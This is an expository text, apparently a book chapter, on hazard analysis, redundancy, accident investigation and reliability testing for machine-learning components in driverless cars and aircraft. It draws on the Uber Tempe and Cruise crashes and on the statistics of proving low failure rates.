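The column for causes is harder to fill in for a learned model. If the cause of a failure is a fogged lens, the analyst can propose a heater. If the model misses a pedestrian, the analyst can write only that it did not generalise, which is equally true of every other mistake it makes. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) includes a worked table with this problem. For a faulty prediction, it gives hardware failure a risk priority number of 5, improper input 30 and a "non-robust model" 240, double the next highest number in the analysis. The table identifies the model as the biggest risk, but it uses a single row to cover nearly everything the model could get wrong.

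The 240 is the product of an occurrence score of 3, a severity score of 8 and a detection score of 10. If a colleague rated detection at 5, the number would fall to 120 and the model would only tie for first place. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes several attempts to make the scores less subjective and more consistent, some with machine learning. One group trained a deep-learning model on operating records of industrial goods and predicted faults with about 95% accuracy. That method requires a history of faults, which a newly trained pedestrian detector doesn't have.

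### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, at MIT. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives this as the main difference from older methods, which were meant to predict accidents from isolated component failures. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the MCAS software followed its specification.

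The analyst first defines the losses and hazards, then draws the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. The third step is to take each command and look for ways in which it could be unsafe. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that analysts check every command against four types of failure. For the emergency brake they could produce this table:

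| Type of unsafe command | Example for the emergency brake |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path |
| Given when harmful | The car brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts one second before the collision instead of four |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car releases the brake before it has slowed enough |

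In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst looks for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command. For example, a pedestrian walks behind a lamp-post, the detector loses her for three images, the braking program treats the missing report as a clear road, and the car releases the brake even though no part has failed. The analyst can then require the program to hold the brake, once emergency braking has begun, until the path has been clear for a full second. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce this without changing the network. STPA also covers the driver, who may wrongly believe that emergency braking works at night because the dashboard shows no warning.

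STPA can be applied to a learned part because it does not need a failure rate, but it does not produce one either. The lamp-post scenario could happen once a day across a fleet or once in ten years, so a regulator who has set a numerical limit could not tell from the table whether the car meets it.

STPA is harder to apply when the learned part issues the commands itself, because the diagram shows only one box with sensor readings going in and motor commands coming out. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to this case and tried it on a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly by reinforcement learning. They divided the analysis by mission phase (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) instead of by component. To find unsafe actions, they then disturbed the drone and recorded its path around a tree. It succeeded every time in calm air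 and in a light breeze, but its success rate fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The researchers attributed most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong.

Using the hazard list, the researchers found a problem that the success rate did not show. The drone passed closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres even in calm air, although it never crashed. They nevertheless concluded that the drone was safe to use in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. That limit is generous, given that the drone failed 5% of its attempts at that wind speed and flew too close to the tree even without wind. They added windy stages to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for a later paper.

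The best evidence from a trial on a system in actual use comes from outside machine learning. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months analysing the reliability of a service. Google's own assessment, made in hindsight, was that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

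It is also unclear how far the results depend on the analyst. Senczyszyn and colleagues used expert judgement to divide up the flight, and they do not report whether a second team would have divided it the same way or found the same unsafe actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. *An LLM-Integrated Framework* suggests that language models could do the repetitive parts and make the results more consistent, but two teams using the same model might both overlook the same hazard. A direct test would be to have two teams analyse the same brake separately and compare their tables.

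### Integrity levels and triggering conditions

Hand-written software has an integrity level instead of a failure rate because programmers who work rigorously can find mistakes in the code and remove them one at a time. But a team can follow every rule for collecting data and training a detector and still produce one that misses pedestrians, so a learned component needs a performance figure as well as an integrity level. Pai expects aviation regulators to demand both.

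*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) argues that adding a simple, thoroughly checked monitor does not generally justify giving a network a low assurance level, as some designers would like. The report is a joint project of the EU's aviation safety agency and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft. It argues that a monitor that can recognise an unsafe situation may have to be as complex as the network it watches, and that even a perfect monitor would only reveal that the network had failed, not make it do its job. It recommends a high level for the network, the software that tracks objects over time and the detector of unfamiliar inputs, taken together, and recommends keeping the network's task as small as possible. Daedalean has an interest in showing that networks can earn a high level, but the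 argument about monitors applies well to the emergency brake, because a monitor that catches missed pedestrians has to be able to recognise pedestrians.

The car industry also has a standard on the safety of the intended functionality, ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a function that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Engineers who apply it look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off hazardous behaviour. For the pedestrian detector, they might start from a known weakness, such as low contrast, and derive a condition from it, such as a person in a dark coat at dusk on a wet road. They then test the detector in that condition. If it fails, they can improve it, restrict the operational design domain or change how the car responds.

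Searching for the circumstances that trigger a failure fills the gap in FMEA's column for causes. The cause of a missed pedestrian can then be described as, for example, a dark coat at dusk, which an engineer can address. However, the search has no natural end. Six circumstances with five values each already give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the list of circumstances comes from people's imagination and earlier accidents.

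Software can do part of the search. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a method that learns a human-readable description of the operating conditions under which a perception component is unreliable. Engineers can use this description in the safety case and on the road. Such a method can only use conditions recorded in the data, so it will not find that umbrellas are a problem if the data do not show who was carrying one.

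### Redundancy and common causes

When one component is not reliable enough, engineers often add another. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, each of which misses once in 10,000 demands, and brakes if either of them reports a pedestrian. If their misses are independent, the AND gate gives

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

so both miss once in 100 million demands. The attraction is obvious: engineers would have to demonstrate only the modest figure for each detector and could get the impressive one by multiplication.

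A common-cause failure spoils this. If a share β of each detector's misses has a cause that affects both, and p is the rate at which each one misses, then

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 10,000 and β at one tenth, the first term is 1 in 100,000 and the second is negligible. The pair is therefore about a thousand times more likely to fail than the 1 in 100 million obtained by multiplying p by itself.

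| Share of misses with a common cause | Both detectors miss about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000,000 demands |
| 0.1% | 9,100,000 |
| 1% | 990,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 |
| 60% | 16,700 |
| All | 10,000 |

Common causes produce most joint misses once they account for more than about one in 10,000 of each detector's misses. It is hard to show that their share is smaller. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. If two detectors were independent, testers would need an average of 100 million demands to see one joint miss.

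The detectors do not need to share a designer, a supplier or a line of code to miss the same people. Some pedestrians are simply harder to see. Give each detector the invented miss rates from the earlier example of distribution shift, 1 in 1,000 by day and 20 in 1,000 at dusk, in a car that meets 5% of its pedestrians at dusk. Even if the two are independent in any given light, both miss

0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.02² ≈ 21 in a million

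whereas multiplying their overall rates gives only 4 in a million.

Redundancy can also increase false alarms, which the calculation for misses leaves out. If the car brakes whenever either detector reports a pedestrian, it acts on the false alarms of both, and ghost braking can nearly double. Requiring both detectors to report the pedestrian makes ghost braking rarer, but the car then misses every pedestrian that either detector misses.

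### Evidence that separate versions fail together

Software engineers argued about independence long before they used learned detectors. In N-version programming, several teams each write a version of the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and a voter picks the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption that the versions fail independently. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), 27 students at two universities took part in the experiment, and each wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one specification and did not communicate. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs.

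*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the programs were individually extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on substantially more inputs than expected. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry, caused most of the joint failures. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done, and stressed that it had examined only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. The experiment did not show that using several versions is useless.

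Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of them failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different agents, underlying models and programming languages did not prevent these shared failures. Many programs computed the circle through three points, although the specification required the smallest circle containing them. The two circles differ when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle.

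Voting still helped because it removes mistakes that only one version makes, though it leaves those that versions share. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which Ron and colleagues call the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for 218 of the average of 387. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

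*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured the correlation between errors in neural networks, rather than readable programs, on small academic image sets. The study varied the training data, architecture and starting weights, but even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60. When misses are rare and equally frequent, this coefficient can be used as β, so 0.60 corresponds to the 60% row of the table, where the second detector improves the car from one miss in 10,000 to one in 16,700. It is unknown whether a correlation measured on fairly common errors holds for very rare ones. Training could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

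More recently, Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. For every pair of detectors, they published two figures from which one can calculate the share of objects that both got wrong (q) and the share that at least one got wrong (u). The two detectors' error rates add up to q + u, so if their errors were independent, q could be at most ((q + u)/2)². The last two columns of this table apply that limit to four of the pairs.

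| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Most that independence allows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% | 4.1 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% | 2.8 |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 3.0% | 2.6 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 1.8 |

The two YOLO models belong to the same family and share the most errors. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, did best of the 21 pairs, but they still failed together nearly twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adding a second model of a different design on the same camera covered more errors than adding a second camera 30 centimetres to the side and feeding it to the same model. The errors include false detections as well as misses. They are far more common than any car maker could accept, so the ratios can help in choosing detectors but cannot be carried over to an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

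Shared inputs can matter as much as shared design. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares eight models that each lacked a different input variable and finds similar errors wherever the remaining variables predicted the outcome well. Errors may also become more alike as models become more accurate, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both find for language models. If pedestrian detectors follow the same pattern, β will rise as p falls, and redundancy will help less as the detectors improve.

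Sensors that rely on different physics are more likely to fail independently. For example, low sun blinds a camera but leaves a radar's distance measurements intact. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recognizes this benefit for isolated weather and light conditions but also describes faults it does not protect against. Software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines them, and wear inside a sensor can interact with bad weather to produce errors that look like ordinary clutter. An analyst who places camera and radar failures under an AND gate should therefore also include failures of shared components, such as the clock, the power supply and the program that merges their data, as separate events under an OR gate above it.

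## Investigating and repairing a fault in a learned controller

Fault analysis will miss some failures, so some learned controllers will cause accidents that have to be investigated. Investigators can establish which inputs led to the command that caused the accident and what would have changed that command, even though a network has no faulty line of code to find. In the best-documented accidents, much of the cause lay in ordinary code and in management.

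### Finding a cause without a faulty line

Suppose a car's learned pedestrian detector fails to detect a man pushing a bicycle across the road at night, and the car hits him. Investigators would start by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same version of the model on a test computer and comparing its outputs with the log. A frozen model should fail to detect the man again. If it detects him, the cause probably lies in the car's computer, in the timing or in the code that prepares the images.

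Replay works only if the commands are unchanged. If investigators want to know what would have happened had the car braked two seconds earlier, they cannot use the images recorded after that earlier braking point, because a slower car would have filmed the man from a different place. They need a simulator to generate the new images.

Investigators next vary the input one feature at a time. They brighten the man's coat, remove the bicycle or move him to a crosswalk. If the detector finds him when the bicycle is removed but still misses him in a brighter coat, the bicycle is the better explanation for the miss. The result holds for one scene only, and the editing itself can affect the output, for example by leaving a smudge where the bicycle was.

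Investigators can then search the training data. If only 12 of the 200,000 pedestrians in it push a bicycle at night (invented figures), having too few examples is a plausible cause. The examples may also be present but labelled "cyclist". To test whether too few examples caused the fault, engineers add more, retrain the model and replay the accident. Success is weak evidence on its own, because retraining can change every weight and the new model may succeed for some other reason. For a fairer test, engineers also train a second model with the same number of extra but unrelated images, and check that it still misses the man.

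The last step is to read the code around the model, which tracks objects over time, predicts their paths and limits the brakes.

### What reading the code settled at Toyota

Investigators may disagree about the cause of a fault even when they can read the code. After many complaints that Toyota cars had accelerated on their own, the US government asked NASA to examine the electronics. NASA's engineers sorted the possible causes by function, such as throttle, pedal and cruise control, and assessed each one in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*. The US Department of Transportation announced in 2011 that the engineers had found no evidence of an electronic cause. The known causes were still sticking pedals and trapped pedals, both mechanical.

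Two years later a jury in Oklahoma heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013) reported that, of several hundred such cases, it was the first in which a jury heard extensive expert testimony on the source code. Michael Barr, an expert for the plaintiffs, said that his team had built on NASA's work but had read more code and spent longer on it. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he adds that the team reviewed the program of a second, monitoring processor, which he says even Toyota had never done, and that it tested real Camrys.

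Barr's argument centred on a part of the program he called Task X. According to a summary of the trial transcript, *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, this task set the throttle angle and ran the cruise control. If corrupted memory stopped it, the throttle could stay open. The stack, a block of memory for temporary data, was one possible source of corruption because it overwrites neighbouring memory if it overflows. Toyota had calculated that the program used 41% of the stack, while Barr put the figure at 94%, according to EDN's *Toyotas killer firmware*. Even 94% is not an overflow, but the code also contained functions that call themselves, which can increase stack use.

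The jury found for the plaintiffs, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on further damages. The code showed that such a failure was possible but not that it had happened on that road, so the plaintiffs also needed physical evidence. Koopman (2014), another of the plaintiffs' experts, points to 150 feet of skid marks, which in his view implied an open throttle while the driver was braking. A critic later attacked the experts' reasoning, and a reply on an engineers' mailing list, *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*, objected that a civil court needs only the balance of probabilities. That difference in standards explains much of the apparent contradiction between NASA, which found no evidence of an electronic cause, and the jury, which had more evidence and could think an electronic cause more likely than not.

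The dispute over the stack would have been easier to settle if the throttle controller had been learned, because a typical neural network performs the same operations every time, so its memory use is simple to calculate. But it would have been harder to determine which sensor readings can make the controller open the throttle.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's outputs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

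| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
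| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Developers usually train the classifier on data, and this one never labelled the victim a pedestrian. That error did not have to be fatal, because the sensors had been measuring her position for more than five seconds. But a fixed rule made the software ignore an object's earlier positions when predicting its path if the object's class had changed, so with each new label it treated her as an object that had just appeared. Even the right label would have helped only if it had lasted, because the designers had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross the road away from a crosswalk, and it would have needed her earlier positions to predict that she was crossing.

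The braking logic made things worse. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no warning during the delay. Afterwards the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

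The speeds in the log show how much these rules cost. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. From 43.2 miles per hour, or 19.3 metres per second, the distance needed to stop at the software's limit of 7 m/s² is

v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

Police put the car's real braking capacity on that road at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 21 metres. In theory, immediate full braking could barely have stopped the car in time. The software also let braking increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so reaching even the permitted 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds.

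The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also blamed Uber's management, which had done little to counter the inattention that supervising automation is known to cause. The company had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn and seldom checked the video of its operators. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, so the design had omitted a common case.

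### The Cruise dragging, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released investigations it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no broken part or software fault and, as with MCAS, the components had done what their designers intended.

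Cruise's deep-learning model, which predicted how other road users would move, mattered most before the collision. During the 2.6 seconds the woman took to cross the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because the model predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care in that situation. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. A hand-written rule against accelerating towards a person on a crosswalk would have prevented the acceleration whatever the model predicted.

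The model also predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision between them, but the planning software checked only whether either path would cross the taxi's path. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and the taxi sent its first braking command half a second after she landed.

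Exponent concluded that the taxi might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking request 0.78 seconds before impact, when the taxi was 21.5 feet away, would have been enough. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, when the taxi was more than 70 feet from the point of impact. Koopman is right that the taxi could have stopped, although it would have had no time to spare if it had begun to react only when she landed.

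The dragging had a different cause. The collision-detection system determined the side of the impact from the object's last tracked position. Only the woman's raised leg was in view of the relevant sensors, and the system recorded a side impact. The taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact, but the prescribed response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but a map error prevented the software from detecting this. The taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping and halted again only because its wheels were turning at different speeds.

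Exponent states that the unstable classification did not affect this response, because the system treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Together, a poor position estimate, a fixed table of responses and a wrong map entry caused the dragging. No one had required the software to determine where the woman was before it moved, or to wait for the remote staff, who connected within five seconds.

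Cruise's management also failed. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but Cruise did not point it out to its regulators that day. It relied on showing them a video, which poor internet connections probably interrupted. When engineers asked whether to ground the fleet, the chief executive and chief operating officer said no, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. California suspended the company's permit three weeks later.

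According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company searched its past driving data and ran simulations for about three weeks to look for similar cases. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven little more than 5 million miles without a driver, so the estimate depended heavily on the simulations. The recall changed the collision-detection system in 950 units, and Cruise says the updated taxi would have stayed still. The recall did not cover the acceleration towards people on crosswalks, although NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had received reports of Cruise cars encroaching on them.

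### Waymo's recalls and the Tesla investigations

The fault that led to Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, was clearly systematic. Two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo said its software had predicted the wrong path because the pickup faced one way and moved another.

The second recall followed a collision with a telephone pole in May 2024. The software had given the pole too low a damage score, and the map lacked the hard edge of the road. Both are entries that an engineer can find and correct. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software again because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo updated its cars, which suggests that the first repair fixed the fault in only some situations.

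A Waymo car later hit a student in Santa Monica, and the student reported minor injuries. The NTSB opened an investigation. By its account, a remote agent called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb. Cruise's taxi, by contrast, had moved off before anyone could check what had happened.

The Tesla investigations concern cars with a human driver, which makes it harder to separate the causes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that was enough, because updated cars had crashed too. In October 2024 it began to investigate Tesla's more advanced system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation into cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane, though opening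 an investigation does not establish that there is a defect.

In the glare cases, the cause could be a network that fails to detect an object ahead, a check that fails to detect that glare has blinded the camera, or a driver who trusts the system too much. The table from Tempe existed because Uber's software recorded a class and a path for each object at every step. An end-to-end model may not produce such intermediate results, in which case investigators would depend almost entirely on replaying and varying the camera images.

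### How repairs work and why they cause new errors

After the Tempe accident, Uber mostly changed rules. The new software kept an object's history when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians who cross anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. According to the NTSB, when Uber simulated the accident with software from September 2018, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on the accident its engineers had been working to prevent.

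Rules of this kind are easy to read and test, but they can have side effects. Uber had introduced the delay to avoid false alarms, so removing it might have brought them back. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour. Its cars had been testing at up to 45 when the woman died, and the result does not show whether false alarms would increase at that speed.

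If the model is at fault, engineers usually collect more examples of the missed case, label them, add them to the old data and train the model again. They also run the old tests on the new version, because changing the weights to correct one answer affects others. A simplified pedestrian detector with two weights shows why. It multiplies a measure of leg movement by 2 and a measure of dark, upright shape by 1, adds the results and reports a pedestrian if the total reaches 10 (all figures are invented).

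| Object | Leg movement | Dark shape | Weights 2 and 1 | Weights 2 and 1.3 | Weights 2.6 and 1 | Weights 2.2 and 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a dark coat | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 10.15 |
| Lamp-post | 0 | 8 | 8 | 10.4 | 8 | 9.2 |
| Flapping banner | 4 | 1 | 9 | 9.3 | 11.4 | 9.95 |

The original detector misses the person. Raising the second weight corrects this, but the car now brakes for lamp-posts. Raising the first weight instead makes it brake for banners. The last pair of weights gets all three objects right, but an engineer would choose it only if the tests included both the lamp-post and the banner. Even these weights could get a fourth object wrong. A real network has millions of weights and far more objects to tell apart. Whether its new version needs fresh approval is a legal question that good test results do not settle.

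A rule outside the model avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights. Engineers could require the car to slow down for any object that moves towards its lane, whatever its class. This rule would have helped in Tempe, but it works only if the sensors detect the object, and it will slow the car for some harmless objects.

### Locating and editing faults inside a network

Researchers have also tried to correct a network directly, as a programmer would correct a line of code, but they first have to decide which weights to change. Engineers can look for a fault in a hand-written program by comparing the lines that run in failed tests with those that run in successful ones. In a typical network, nearly all the weights take part in every calculation, so researchers instead rank them by how strongly they influence the wrong outputs and how little they influence the right ones. The ranking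 identifies useful places to intervene, but it does not show that those weights caused the fault, since a change elsewhere might correct it equally well.

The next task is to find new values for the weights. In the miniature detector, the weights must give the person a score of at least 10 and the other two objects scores below 10. With the measurements fixed, these conditions are linear, so linear programming can find the smallest change that satisfies all of them or show that none exists. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur developed a repair method on this principle in 2021. It changes a single layer of a network and guarantees the specified corrections if it finds a solution.

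The best repair results on control tasks come from small networks. In 2022 Xiaodong Yang and colleagues repaired networks for aircraft collision avoidance and a learned controller for a simulated rocket landing. They calculated which inputs led to outputs that broke specified safety rules, then retrained the networks until no such inputs remained, with little loss of performance. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs and 300 neurons each, and their safety rules are short formulas about distances, speeds and angles.

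A pedestrian detector has hundreds of thousands of inputs or more, and no formula describes every image of a man pushing a bicycle. Engineers can require the edited detector to give the right answer for the images in the accident log. They have to test it on images they did not use for training or the repair to learn whether it also recognises other people with bicycles, and whether the vehicle now brakes for lamp-posts.

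## Testing and the amount of operation it requires

To test a controller, engineers run it, compare its behaviour with the correct behaviour and count the failures. They do not need to read any code, so testing works for both learned and hand-written controllers. But showing that failures are very rare takes an enormous amount of operation.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

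(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Testers who want 95% confidence run the machine long enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3/p

To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 hours, the machine has to run for about 3,000 hours without failing. If it fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4,700 hours, and if it fails twice, to about 6,300 hours.

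Here 95% confidence means that a machine with a failure rate of p or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that this machine is 95% likely to meet the target, because that also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the machine met the target.

The rule assumes that the machine and its conditions stay the same. Retraining changes the machine, so the earlier hours do not automatically count for the new version. Conditions matter just as much. An engineer on a safety mailing list calculated that driving 100 cars 10,000 miles each could show, with 95% confidence, that they match the human crash rate. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

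In civil aviation, the usual limit for catastrophic failure conditions is one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, showing that a system meets this limit takes 3 billion hours of testing, or 1,000 machines running without pause for about 342 years. The limit is still reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that if 1,000 aircraft each had one system failing at this rate, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. Aviation exempts software from such limits, which Littlewood and Strigini think is unreasonable when engineers state every other risk as a number.

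### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to cars. Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

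Driverless cars will not have a perfect record, and it takes longer still to show that they are better than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles needed for three claims, each at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (no events during the test) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
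| The rate is lower than the human rate, if the true improvement is 20% | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the bottom row, the test has a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. The mileage required depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Cars that cut deaths by only 5% would need 215 billion miles, while the same formula gives about 1.1 billion for cars that halved them. The human death rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched human drivers then would have been much less safe than them by 2013.

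### Why faster software testing does not solve the problem

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines several ways to shorten these tests, including running many copies of the system at once. But a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so even 10,000 copies would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

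Another approach is to correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement using a reliability growth model. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as programmers removed faults. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

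Testers can also feed inputs to the software faster than it would receive them in use. For a system that makes one decision a month, a test at ten inputs per second could reach the target in 16 days. A flight-control system already handles ten or more inputs per second in normal use, so there is little time to save. The tester also has to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. A computer can quickly run a neural network on stored images, but someone still has to identify the images that contain a pedestrian.

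Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor describes the unknown failure rate by a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. They began with a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. If the system then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for a further s hours is

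t / (t + s)

After a year of operation without failure, the chance of another year without failure is only 50:50. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

Debugging brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A good development process can't make up for the limits of testing either. If all n products of a method have succeeded, and the assessor knows nothing else about the method, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even after ten successes in a row, the next product has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

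IEC 61508 is the main standard for industrial safety electronics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for validation at its highest integrity level, but states elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Combining earlier evidence with operation

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) combine evidence from operation with what engineers knew before the road test, for example from simulation or from checks on a simple subsystem that stops the car. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor supplies only a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets our engineering goal", because specifying a complete prior would involve a lot of guesswork. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the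 one that gives the least favourable result.

If θ is the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is at or below the goal ε, and the car then drives n miles without a failure, the confidence that its rate is below a less demanding limit p is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

If p is the human death rate and the goal ε is 100 times lower, an assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, about the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. One who starts at 90% needs 69 million, and one who starts at 10% needs 476 million.

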